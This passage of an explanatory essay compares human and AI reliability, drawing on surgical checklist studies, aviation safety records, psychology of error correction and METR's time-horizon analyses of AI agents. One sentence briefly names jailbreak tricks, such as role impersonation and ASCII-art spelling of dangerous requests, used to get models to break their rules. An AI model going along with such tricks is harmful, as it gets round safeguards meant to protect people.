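The study was not randomised and did not establish exactly why outcomes improved. The teams may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, though results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room. At one hospital, staff were already carrying out all six measures for 94% of patients, and that rate did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings introduced with the checklist may have helped, or some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the checklist.

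A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), found almost no effect. It compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with about 106,000 in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could be due to chance. The result is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

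Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. In Global News's *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*, Jason Leitch, clinical director of Scotland's National Health Service, said the hospitals had not implemented it properly. Scotland had cut surgical deaths by 23% over six years, but the checklist was only one of the measures it used. The surgeon Lucian Leape wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's coverage, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, questioned whether staff had used the checklist as faithfully as hospitals reported.

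Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain, while the rate at the other four halved. Together, the two studies suggest that a written procedure helps where people had been omitting important steps and the procedure changes what they do, and that merely requiring one is not enough.

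### Half a century of safer flying

Commercial aviation has the longest record of improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT counted one death per 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). That is a 39-fold improvement, or 1.6 nines, with the risk roughly halving every decade.

Human nature did not change in that time, so pilots cannot have become 39 times as careful on their own. But aircraft also improved, and some of the gain would have come even if pilots had never made a mistake. Barnett credits collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators, but the study did not measure what each contributed.

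Differences between countries also suggest that the setting matters. In the least safe group of countries, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group during the same five years, a difference nearly as large as the change over half a century. Both groups rely on human pilots, though their training may differ, and the airlines differ in equipment, maintenance and airports.

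The airline association IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, including any that caused major damage, and eight of the 51 were fatal. IATA's director general said that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned several survivable accidents into fatal ones. Removing such obstacles lowers the harm share when a landing goes wrong, even though it doesn't help pilots land.

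### Safeguards that fit one kind of mistake

If people designed these safeguards around their own mistakes, the safeguards may work less well for a machine that makes different ones. Schneier and Sanders argue that this is the main difficulty with AI. They think human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, make several related mistakes together, get worse when tired, and often know when they don't know enough. Language models make mistakes that seem scattered at random across subjects, and state them as confidently as anything else.

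An invented example shows why the pattern of mistakes matters. A clerk processes ten forms of each of ten types and gets ten of the hundred wrong. A supervisor checks one form of each type and, if it contains a mistake, checks the rest of that type. If the ten mistakes are on the ten tax forms, the supervisor is certain to find them all. If there is one mistake in each type, the supervisor will find about one in total, because checking the rest of that type will turn up no others. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but the share of mistakes repaired falls from 100% to about 10%.

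An AI system could thus do worse than a person in the same job even if it made no more mistakes, because the job's safeguards were designed to catch human mistakes. The comparison would be unfair in that sense, but the extra harm would still be real for an employer deciding today whether to use the system.

AI mistakes may not be as strange as Schneier and Sanders suggest. They wrote in January 2025 and acknowledged some similarities themselves. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, resemble the ones fraudsters use on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not fool a person.

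More recent experiments have found closer similarities. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems, and both tended to get the same ones wrong. Even mistakes that seemed peculiar to one model recurred in others, which suggests that they are not random. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers into categories and found a similar mix in people and models. However, the order in which material appeared affected the models' answers less strongly and less consistently than people's.

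People did quite badly on the problems in both studies, with an accuracy of about 60% in the second. Similar mistakes are easiest to find on tasks that both people and machines often get wrong. In a job that people do well, most of a machine's mistakes will be ones an experienced supervisor has rarely seen, so they may look strange even if models make them predictably. Engineers can at least design for predictable mistakes, and safeguards built for AI systems try to do so.

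### Can people become reliable at almost anything?

One participant in the exchange that produced the three explanations rejected the selection explanation outright. The participant argued that people seem able to become reliable at almost anything they take up, so it can hardly matter which tasks became jobs. The participant also doubted that machines were more reliable than people at anything beyond trivial tasks, but Waymo's driving record now contradicts this.

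The participant who had proposed the job-based explanation replied that people become reliable with help. People could not do many jobs safely unaided 150 or 200 years ago, the participant said, so they built tools that made human error matter less. AI systems had not yet benefited from such tools. A commenter under alyssavance's post said much the same about surgery, which used to be far deadlier and became safe through many years of better tools, methods and training.

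This reply replaces most of the selection claim with a claim about adaptation. If people can take a task they do badly and make it safe, the tasks that became jobs need not have suited them from the start. But the objection still partly holds, because people did the adapting. They noticed what went wrong, worked out why and changed the procedure, using the same abilities they use to correct errors and learn.

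Accident rates also vary greatly with experience within a single workplace. One steel company found that workers in their first 30 days had accidents at twelve times the company average, according to Crawford. These people all worked for the same company, yet their accident rates differed by more than one nine, so the equipment alone did not make the experienced workers safe. Some of the difference may have arisen because careless workers left early or newcomers got the worst jobs. Many professions deliberately screen people by refusing a licence to anyone who fails the training, so a comparison with the average airline pilot leaves out everyone who could not become one.

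There are limits to what people can learn, even with tools and strong incentives. For example, they have tried for generations to predict stock prices, and the rewards for success are enormous. Feedback in such work is so noisy that practice and set procedures don't seem to help much.

Another commenter under alyssavance's post questioned whether this matters. The commenter argued that if people are reliable only with the right training and procedures, and AI systems cannot use them, then people are still the more reliable workers and should keep the jobs. That is a sensible rule for hiring, but the cause of the gap still matters because a workplace can change much faster than the basic abilities of a person or a model.

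### Observations that would separate the two claims

Selection and adaptation lead to different expectations about the same measurements.

| Measurement | If selection explains the gap | If adaptation explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people and machines on a random sample of tasks, with equal safeguards | The gap disappears | The gap narrows because of the safeguards, whichever tasks are in the sample |
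| Follow one task over several decades | People's failure rate barely changes | Serious failures become much rarer |
| Take away the guards, checks and procedures | People remain reliable | People become much less reliable |
| Count mistakes as well as accidents | People make few mistakes in their jobs | People make many mistakes, but few do serious harm |

The long records from factories and aviation fit adaptation better than selection, since steelmaking and flying were already jobs when they were much more dangerous. The evidence is imperfect because the work itself changed. When a machine took over clearing jams, workers no longer did the most dangerous part of their job, which is a kind of selection within a single occupation. A better study would follow one step that stayed the same, such as landing in a crosswind.

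Counts of everyday mistakes also suggest that people look reliable because jobs have adapted to their mistakes and because they can catch their own slips. People make errors in a few per cent of spreadsheet formulas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that office jobs consist only of things people do almost perfectly.

Removing safeguards from real work would be unethical, but researchers could do it in a flight or driving simulator. They could switch off the warnings, take away the checklist and the second pilot, and count how many more flights crash. If they also tested an AI system under both conditions, they could see how much of its disadvantage came from safeguards that suit only people.

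A random sample of tasks is the hardest evidence to obtain, because nobody has a list of every possible task. Narayanan describes the basic test, which is to choose a set of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result will depend on which tasks are chosen. Researchers could start with things that people attempt without being paid, such as repairing a tap or filling in a tax return. No employer has filtered those tasks, although most of them still involve tools designed for human hands.

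## How do people notice and repair their own mistakes?

According to the error-correction explanation, people make mistakes all the time but notice most of them, often within a fraction of a second, and correct them before they cause harm.

People can repair a mistake they notice only if they have a way to act on it. On 3 August 1985, a traffic controller at Assier in France sent a train onto a single-track line while a late-running train was still coming the other way. He realised his error almost at once but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died. In *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of laboratory research on error correction, Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) point out that a radio would have prevented the collision.

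### Slips, lapses and wrong plans

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, because the plan was right and the action went wrong. A nurse who forgets a dose until it is late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing it should be adjusted, has made what Reason calls a mistake, because the doctor acted as intended but the plan was wrong. In everyday use, "mistake" also covers slips and lapses.

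Slips are easier to notice because the person still has the right intention in mind and can compare the action with it. The doctor who wrote 5 milligrams may see the missing decimal point when glancing back at the prescription. The junior doctor can reread the prescription many times without finding anything wrong, because it matches the intention, and could learn of the error only from the patient's condition, a colleague or a textbook. Reason adds, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, that wrong plans can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may disagree about whether they were wrong even after the problem is noticed.

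A slip can still do great harm if there is no time to correct it. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Reason argues that the severity of the outcome depends more on circumstances than on the psychology of the error. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster makes the same kind of slip as a reactor operator who works the wrong control.

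### Noticing an error as it happens

In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began to study how people correct simple slips. He used choice reaction tasks, in which a participant might have to press a button with the right thumb when a blue light appears and with the left thumb when a yellow one does. People who hurry sometimes press the wrong button. When Rabbitt asked participants to correct such errors, they corrected most of them, although nothing on the display showed when they had made one.

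They also made the corrections faster than they normally responded to the lights, so they could not have been reacting to the display afresh. In a later experiment that Vidal and colleagues describe, correct responses took 382 milliseconds on average and wrong ones 314, but corrections came only 179 milliseconds after the wrong press. A thumb muscle starts to contract at least 70 milliseconds before the button goes down, so the correction was under way about 110 milliseconds after the error.

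People can notice and correct their mistakes without seeing the result. *What is left after an error?* cites a study in which skilled typists still detected and corrected their errors very well when Rabbitt covered their hands and hid the text from them.

Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp suggest how people notice their own mistakes. In the early 1990s, Falkenstein and colleagues and then Gehring and colleagues described a sharp change in voltage that accompanies errors, now called the error-related negativity. When someone presses the wrong button in an experiment, the change begins before the button goes down and peaks shortly afterwards. It appeared even in a patient who had lost the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of movement from her limbs. Because she could not feel what her hand did, her brain must have compared the command it had sent with the one it should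 have sent.

Researchers first thought the signal was an error detector because they saw it only when people made errors. Better methods of separating overlapping brain signals then revealed a smaller version on correct responses, apparently from the same part of the brain. The signal also grows when a response is correct but late. In most studies, it is as large for errors people fail to notice as for those they notice, so it is weak evidence that a person knows about an error. These findings suggest that the brain evaluates every action to some degree, but exactly what the signal represents remains unsettled.

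People can correct a mistake without noticing it. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* reports a test in which participants had to look away from a target as soon as it appeared. They looked towards it by mistake on 27.5% of trials and noticed only about half of these errors. Even so, they immediately moved their eyes to the right place after 75% of all the errors. They corrected 93% of the errors they did not notice but only 64% of those they did, perhaps because a wrong glance is easier to notice when it lasts. False alarms, which can cancel the benefit of repairs, occurred on under 5% of correct trials.

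### Stopping and slowing down

Electrodes on the thumbs can detect repairs that are too small to see. On some trials with a correct response, the muscle of the wrong thumb contracts briefly, too weakly to press its button, before the correct thumb responds. Researchers call this a partial error. Dividing the number of partial errors by the number of all wrong movements, complete or partial, gives the share that people stopped in time, which is close to a direct measurement of the repair share (*r*).

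In one experiment, young adults pressed the wrong button on 3.5% of trials and started a wrong movement but stopped it on another 10.1%. For children aged 8 or 12, the figures were 9.7% and 29%. Both groups stopped about three-quarters of their wrong movements, so the children made more errors because they started more wrong movements. In patients with Parkinson's disease, medication led to more wrong button presses only because the patients stopped fewer of their wrong movements.

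Haste has a similar effect in healthy adults. In another experiment, they stopped 93% of their wrong movements when they aimed for accuracy, but only 71% when they aimed for speed. The share they failed to stop rose from 7% to 29%, so they would press the wrong button about four times as often even if they started no more wrong movements.

When errors can be repaired at successive stages, the fractions left unrepaired at each stage multiply. The young adults began a wrong movement on 13.6% of trials and completed it on 3.5%. If they then corrected four in five of the completed errors (an assumed figure), 0.7% of trials would end with the wrong answer. The two stages would repair 95% of the original errors and add 1.3 nines of reliability.

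After an error, people usually respond more slowly to the next signal, but they are not always more accurate and are sometimes less so. Vidal and colleagues think the error first distracts people, which makes the next response slower and worse, and that people become more careful only later. In an experiment by Jentzsch and Dudschig, accuracy after an error fell when the next signal came quickly and tended to rise when the gap was longer. In fast work without pauses, one mistake can therefore make another more likely.

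### Finding the cause and putting it right

In speech, researchers can observe people both noticing and repairing their mistakes. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) asked 53 Dutch speakers to describe patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The speakers interrupted themselves 959 times in 2,809 descriptions, about once every three descriptions. Of these interruptions, 42% were to fix an error, such as the wrong colour, and 30% were to improve words that were correct but ambiguous or imprecise.

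Levelt concluded that speakers stop almost as soon as they detect trouble, even in the middle of a phrase. They broke off inside the faulty word in 23% of the repairs that fixed errors, but in only 7% of those that improved the wording. He proposed that people monitor their own speech, aloud and in their heads, with the same abilities they use to understand others, and compare what they hear with what they meant to say.

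A speaker who makes a slip of the tongue has little to diagnose, because they knew the right word all along. Nooteboom and Quené (2019), in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, had people recite tongue twisters and found that speakers often corrected an error without pausing after they interrupted themselves. They also concluded that speakers rarely repair an error before any of it is heard, whereas people in button tasks stop most wrong movements in time.

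In harder work, people must recognise a bad result without knowing the right one. In Allwood and Montgomery (1982), *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, ten people thought aloud as they solved two statistical problems, and ten others were told to check each step. The participants detected 25 of 56 errors, and about half of those they detected were calculation errors. They most often noticed an error when a calculation produced an extreme value. Looking for extreme values cannot catch an error that leads to a plausible number, such as choosing an unsuitable test and carrying it out correctly. The instructions to check removed only nine errors.

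Sometimes people can repair the damage before they understand the cause. Suppose a crew enters the approach to runway 26R into the aircraft's computer instead of 26L, misses the error when checking, and then notices the aircraft heading for the wrong runway. The pilots could search the computer for the faulty entry, but it is quicker to switch off the autopilot and fly to the right runway by hand. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) recommends flying by hand and leaving the analysis until later. An interview study from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, concluded that repairing an error should present few problems once the crew has detected it, which makes detection the main obstacle.

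### What observers see in the cockpit

Airlines have measured errors in ordinary skilled work on a large scale. In a programme that began in the 1990s, trained observers sit in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights and record each error, who detected it and what followed. Airlines and pilots' associations agree in advance to keep the data confidential, so that crews fly as they normally would. The programme's premise is that crews make errors every day and that how they manage those errors matters most (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003).

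Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 such flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 13,675 errors, or about three per flight, and saw at least one on 80% of flights. This rate is far lower than the one error every six minutes that a commenter under alyssavance's post recalled, but the observers counted only errors they could recognise from the spare seat.

Pilots sometimes take shortcuts on purpose. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews averaged 3.9 unintentional errors on flights where they deliberately broke procedure and 2.1 on flights where they didn't. Breaking procedure may lead to errors, or less careful crews may be more likely to do both.

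Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. But only 25% of all errors had consequences, with 6% leading to another error and 19% to what the programme calls an undesired aircraft state, such as flying too fast or lining up with the wrong taxiway. So at least 20% of errors had no consequences even without any response from the crew. Those errors are evidence of safety margins in flying rather than of pilots' ability to correct themselves.

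The consequences varied greatly with the type of error. Merritt and Klinect give each type's share in round fractions, so the last column below is approximate.

| Type of error | Example | Share of all errors | Share of errors with consequences | Chance that an error had consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft handling | Wrong flap setting | one-third | three-quarters | 56% |
| Procedural | Missed checklist item | one-half | just under one-quarter | 11% |
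| Communication | Wrong reply to air traffic control | one-sixth | a few per cent | 5% |

A handling error such as a wrong setting changes what the aircraft does straight away, while a missed checklist item matters only if the item itself was wrong. So pilots are not necessarily worse at noticing handling errors. Time also seems to matter. About 34% of errors during descent and landing had consequences, compared with 19% in the rest of the flight, when crews usually have longer to recover.

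### The cockpit figures in the model

These counts let us estimate the model's three quantities for one real job. For serious losses, the calculation below uses IATA's figure of eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Flying was somewhat more dangerous when the observers collected their data, and not every accident begins with a crew error, so the results are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

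| Event | Number per flight | Number for each fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crew error | 3.0 | 14.6 million |
| Crew error with no response | 1.4 | 6.6 million |
| Undesired aircraft state | 0.57 | 2.8 million |

The raw error rate is three per flight. Crews responded to at most 55% of errors, and some responses must have failed, so the repair share is at most 55%. Taking 55%, the harm share (*h*), which is the fraction of unrepaired errors that end in a fatal accident, is about one in 6.6 million. Fatal accidents are 7.2 nines rarer than errors. Repair contributes about a third of a nine, and the low harm share contributes the other 6.8.

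In this calculation, error correction accounts for almost none of the safety of flying. That may be an underestimate, because the harm share covers everything that happened after the crew's first chance to respond, and much of that may also be repair. For example, a crew that has let the aircraft get too fast will usually notice and slow down. If crews correct 999 of every 1,000 undesired aircraft states, repair would account for three of the nines instead. Merritt and Klinect's figures are not enough to determine how many they correct.

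One result suggests that a good part of the 6.8 nines does come from safety margins. On 5% of flights, the aircraft was outside the limits for speed, height or alignment as it came in to land. Crews are supposed to abandon such a landing and try again, but they did so only 5% of the time. At 2025 traffic levels, that would mean about 1.8 million landings a year that should have been abandoned, compared with eight fatal accidents of all kinds. Some crews probably steadied the aircraft on the way down, but the others landed safely without making the prescribed repair.

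### What people miss

Levelt could count missed errors as well as repairs in his recordings because he could check every colour name against the pattern. The speakers named the wrong colour 472 times and corrected 218 of those errors (46%). They corrected about 15% of the errors that came well before the end of a phrase and 57% of those at the end, so people seem to pay more attention to their own speech as a phrase ends. A few speakers may have noticed an error without correcting it, so the share of errors detected may be higher than 46%.

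The table below converts the measured rates into nines.

| Task | What went wrong | Share repaired or detected | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons, aiming for accuracy | Wrong thumb began to move | 93% | 1.2 |
| Looking away from a target | Eyes went to the target | 75% | 0.6 |
| Pressing buttons, aiming for speed | Wrong thumb began to move | 71% | 0.5 |
| Flying an airliner | Any crew error | at most 55% | 0.3 |
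| Describing a pattern | Wrong colour name | 46% | 0.3 |
| Solving statistical problems | Any error | 45% | 0.3 |

The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but people catch the largest share of their errors when the right answer is obvious and the error is only in the movement. In more complicated work they miss around half. Even the best detection rate in the table would add little more than one nine of reliability, so a single chance to notice an error cannot explain a gap of several nines.

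Reasoning errors also differ in timing from hasty movements. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* introduced a timed reasoning task in which people make many errors without noticing them. Participants took longer over wrong answers than right ones, whereas in simple button tasks wrong answers come faster. The researchers think this suggests a problem with the reasoning itself, such as a lapse of memory or attention, rather than a hasty movement. Someone who has reasoned badly has no correct intention to compare the answer with.

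People can also practise an error for years with complete confidence. Reason gives the example of a technician who rewired signalling equipment shortly before the Clapham rail disaster in London, and who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. This would not have felt wrong to him, since he did what he meant to do and the method had presumably caused no trouble before. Similarly, a doctor who mistakes a child's meningitis for flu during a flu epidemic may not sense an error, because most of the other feverish children really do have flu.

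### How much depends on the surroundings

The experiments with typists and buttons suggest that people catch simple slips without outside help. *Internal and external information in error processing* supports this. When participants pressed the wrong button, the brain's error signal appeared as they pressed it. There was no reliable further signal when the display showed that they were wrong, apparently because they already knew.

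But even these corrections depend on what people can see. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that Rabbitt's participants corrected fewer errors when the signal appeared only briefly. He compared a decision to a committee vote in which someone announces the result too early and later votes reveal the right answer. The votes stand for evidence from the signal, so fewer late votes come in if the signal disappears.

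On a harder task, people judge their own performance badly without feedback. In *Prefrontal Neural Activity When Feedback Is Not Relevant to Adjust Performance*, one group learned after each response whether it was right, while another saw uninformative feedback. Both groups later overestimated how many answers they had got wrong, but the group with uninformative feedback was much further off. It guessed 58% when the true figure was 27%, while the other group guessed 42% when the true figure was 29%.

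Feedback can also work over months. Continental Airlines showed its pilots the results of its 1996 cockpit observations and trained them in managing errors. When observers returned in 2000, they recorded 70% fewer approaches outside the required limits. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the airline may have helped. The pilots could already see their instruments, but the programme added a record of how often they and their colleagues had continued approaches that were outside the limits.

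The commenter who mentioned pilots' errors thought that quick correction is central to human safety, but only where the surroundings reveal an error before it becomes fatal. A driver who gets too close to the car ahead can see the gap shrinking and has several moments in which to brake. Suppose the driver has a 50% chance of noticing the error at each moment. After one chance, half of the errors remain uncorrected, but after ten independent chances only one in 1,024 does, a gain of three nines. The 50% depends on the driver, while the number of chances depends on the road, the windscreen and the distance between the cars.

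However, the chances are rarely independent. A driver looking at a phone misses all ten chances, and one who has misunderstood a road sign will read the situation the same way each time. Looking again at the same evidence is therefore a much better way to correct slips than wrong plans. People tend to discover that a plan is wrong only when they get new information or when someone else questions what they are doing.

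## Do people and AI agents fail differently as tasks get longer?

In complicated work, people miss about half of their errors, but in a long task they have more than one chance to notice each error. If they recover from mistakes better than AI agents do, their advantage should grow as tasks get longer. Checking this requires success rates for people and agents on the same tasks, from very short ones to ones that take a day or more. METR, which times skilled people on the tasks it gives agents, has collected such data.

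### How METR measures the length of a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested people and agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files contains commands for the computer, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

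To find out how long each task takes people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, and used its own staff for the shortest tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks.

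These task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to it. When outside contractors worked on problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

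Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, *h* was 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

A time horizon is an amount of human work. METR (2026) has since stressed that it does not measure how long an AI system can work independently.

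### A constant risk of failure

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate stays the same throughout a task, as it does for a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in its thousandth year than in its first. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

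chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, because the agent has to succeed at both halves. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

High reliability requires much shorter tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.99 gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/70, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 50 seconds. The 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

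The curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value of 15 minutes was within the margin of error.

We would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one step meant failing the task. Ord thought a constant rate also suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

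### People's success falls more slowly

METR's testers often failed too, and Kwa and colleagues plotted their success against the length of the task. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success would fall to 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. In fact, it was still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 12.5% and 6.25% as the predictions for 6 and 12 hours, which halves the chance at each doubling instead of squaring it. The difference from a constant rate is therefore larger than the essay implies.)

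Ord suggested better error correction as one possible reason for the difference between people and agents. If people repair failed parts of a task and agents don't, people should do better on long tasks than we would predict from their results on short ones. Ord called for a proper statistical comparison of how success rates change with task length for people and agents.

Gus Hamilton published one in January 2026 and updated it in February. He fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

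chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The new number, *k*, is the shape parameter. When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as a person's risk of dying does in old age. When *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so a person or AI agent that has worked longer without failing is less likely to fail in the next stretch.

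Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour if *k* is 0.6, and 23% if *k* is 0.37.

Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord did not count the better fit by itself as evidence, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord put the typical AI value of *k* at about 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed over several years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower throughout a task, not because those rates fell faster as the task went on.

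### Equal horizons, different curves

A low *k* does not make a worker more reliable on every task. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of two hours. The table shows how often each would succeed on tasks of 12 minutes and 20 hours, with a constant hazard rate for comparison.

| Worker | *k* | Success at 12 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 20 hours | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
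|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1 | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| Typical AI agent | 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 6% | about 1/1,200 |
| Person | 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 20% | about 1/93,000 |

The person succeeds about three times as often as the agent on the 20-hour task, but fails at 26% of the 12-minute tasks, compared with the agent's 16%. The person's 99% horizon would be under a tenth of a second, so the curve cannot describe real people at that level. It still shows that the same low *k* gives people a higher success rate than agents on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks.

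METR's shortest tasks give some support to that pattern. Each was a single step that took a person up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which team in a company should deal with an alert. People succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, even though METR had already dropped the tasks that more than one person failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 99% to 100%.

### Does the human curve show better error correction?

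Repairing a larger share of mistakes does not by itself change the shape of the curve. In the simple model of mistakes and repairs, a worker who repairs 90% of mistakes instead of none has a hazard rate one-tenth as high at every step. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that lowering the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by that factor. So the worker's horizon *h* becomes ten times longer, while *k* stays the same.

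Repair lowers *k* only if a larger share of mistakes is repaired as the task goes on. This might happen in programming, for example, because a programmer can run tests on a half-finished program to find mistakes. But *k* would also fall if mistakes became rarer over time, for instance because people who misunderstand the instructions go wrong early and everyone else has little trouble later. Nor does a constant hazard rate show that agents recover badly, because an agent that made mistakes at a constant rate and repaired half of them at every stage would also have a constant hazard rate.

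Judging by METR's records of failed attempts, *k* may be a poor measure of how well agents recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and found that 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a later OpenAI model, 2 of 32 failures had this cause. Agents had apparently become better at trying something else after a failed action, but *k* hardly changed. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

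### People who gave up

METR wanted to time people's successful attempts, not to measure how often people succeed. It paid testers bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others, so a tester who realised that a task would take all day could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly, or giving up, and moving to another task. Of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 succeeded.

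Kwa and colleagues distrust the human time horizon of 1.5 hours because they paid testers for up to eight hours on a task and would have expected a horizon of about that length. Many of the failures seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise, so they are weak evidence of how well people repair their mistakes.

Quitting could make people's success fall either more slowly or more quickly as tasks get longer. If people abandon the same share of tasks at every length, their success starts low and then falls slowly, which gives a low *k* even if those who continue never correct their mistakes. If they mostly abandon the longest tasks, better incentives would make their success fall even more slowly than it does in METR's data. Telling which happened would require knowing which attempts people gave up on and when.

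### Pooling people of unequal skill

Another possible explanation, which Ord raised in 2025, is that METR's human curve combines many people. A group whose members have different hazard rates can have a falling hazard rate overall, even if each member's rate is constant.

Suppose that half the testers have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of eight hours. On one-hour tasks, the weaker half succeed 50% of the time and the stronger half 92%, for an average of 71%. On eight-hour tasks, the weaker half almost always fail and the stronger half succeed 50% of the time, for an average of 25%. If the group had kept failing at the rate of the first hour, its success on eight-hour tasks would be 0.71^8, or 6%.

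The group's hazard rate appears to drop from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth because the weaker people have mostly failed by then, and those left had a low hazard rate from the start. Nobody in the group has become more careful or fixed any mistakes. The group's 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours, and 6% of its attempts succeed on tasks ten times that long, the same share as on a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6.

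Combining tasks of unequal difficulty has the same effect. Ord noted in a footnote that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others, which could make the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. This could explain why *k* is below 1 for AI models. It should also lower *k* for people, who did the same tasks.

Each AI model has its own curve, but the human curve combines results from different people as well as different tasks. We would therefore expect people to have a lower *k* than AI models even if each person failed in the same way as an agent. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 this explains. To find out, METR would need to have the same people attempt many tasks of every length and fit a separate curve to each person.

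### Longer tasks are also harder

METR scores each attempt at the end and does not record when it went wrong. The hazard rates therefore come from comparing tasks of different lengths, which also differ in other ways. A task can take eight hours because it has many easy parts or because one part is very hard.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that people's confidence in their own long-term reliability applies only to tasks that get longer without getting harder. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, yet people regularly finish month-long projects. Tasks on this curve may therefore become harder as well as longer, more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a month of routine programming.

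How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine. One job in METR's own code was to write simple comments in ten files. Maintainers did it in under five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, each feature lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

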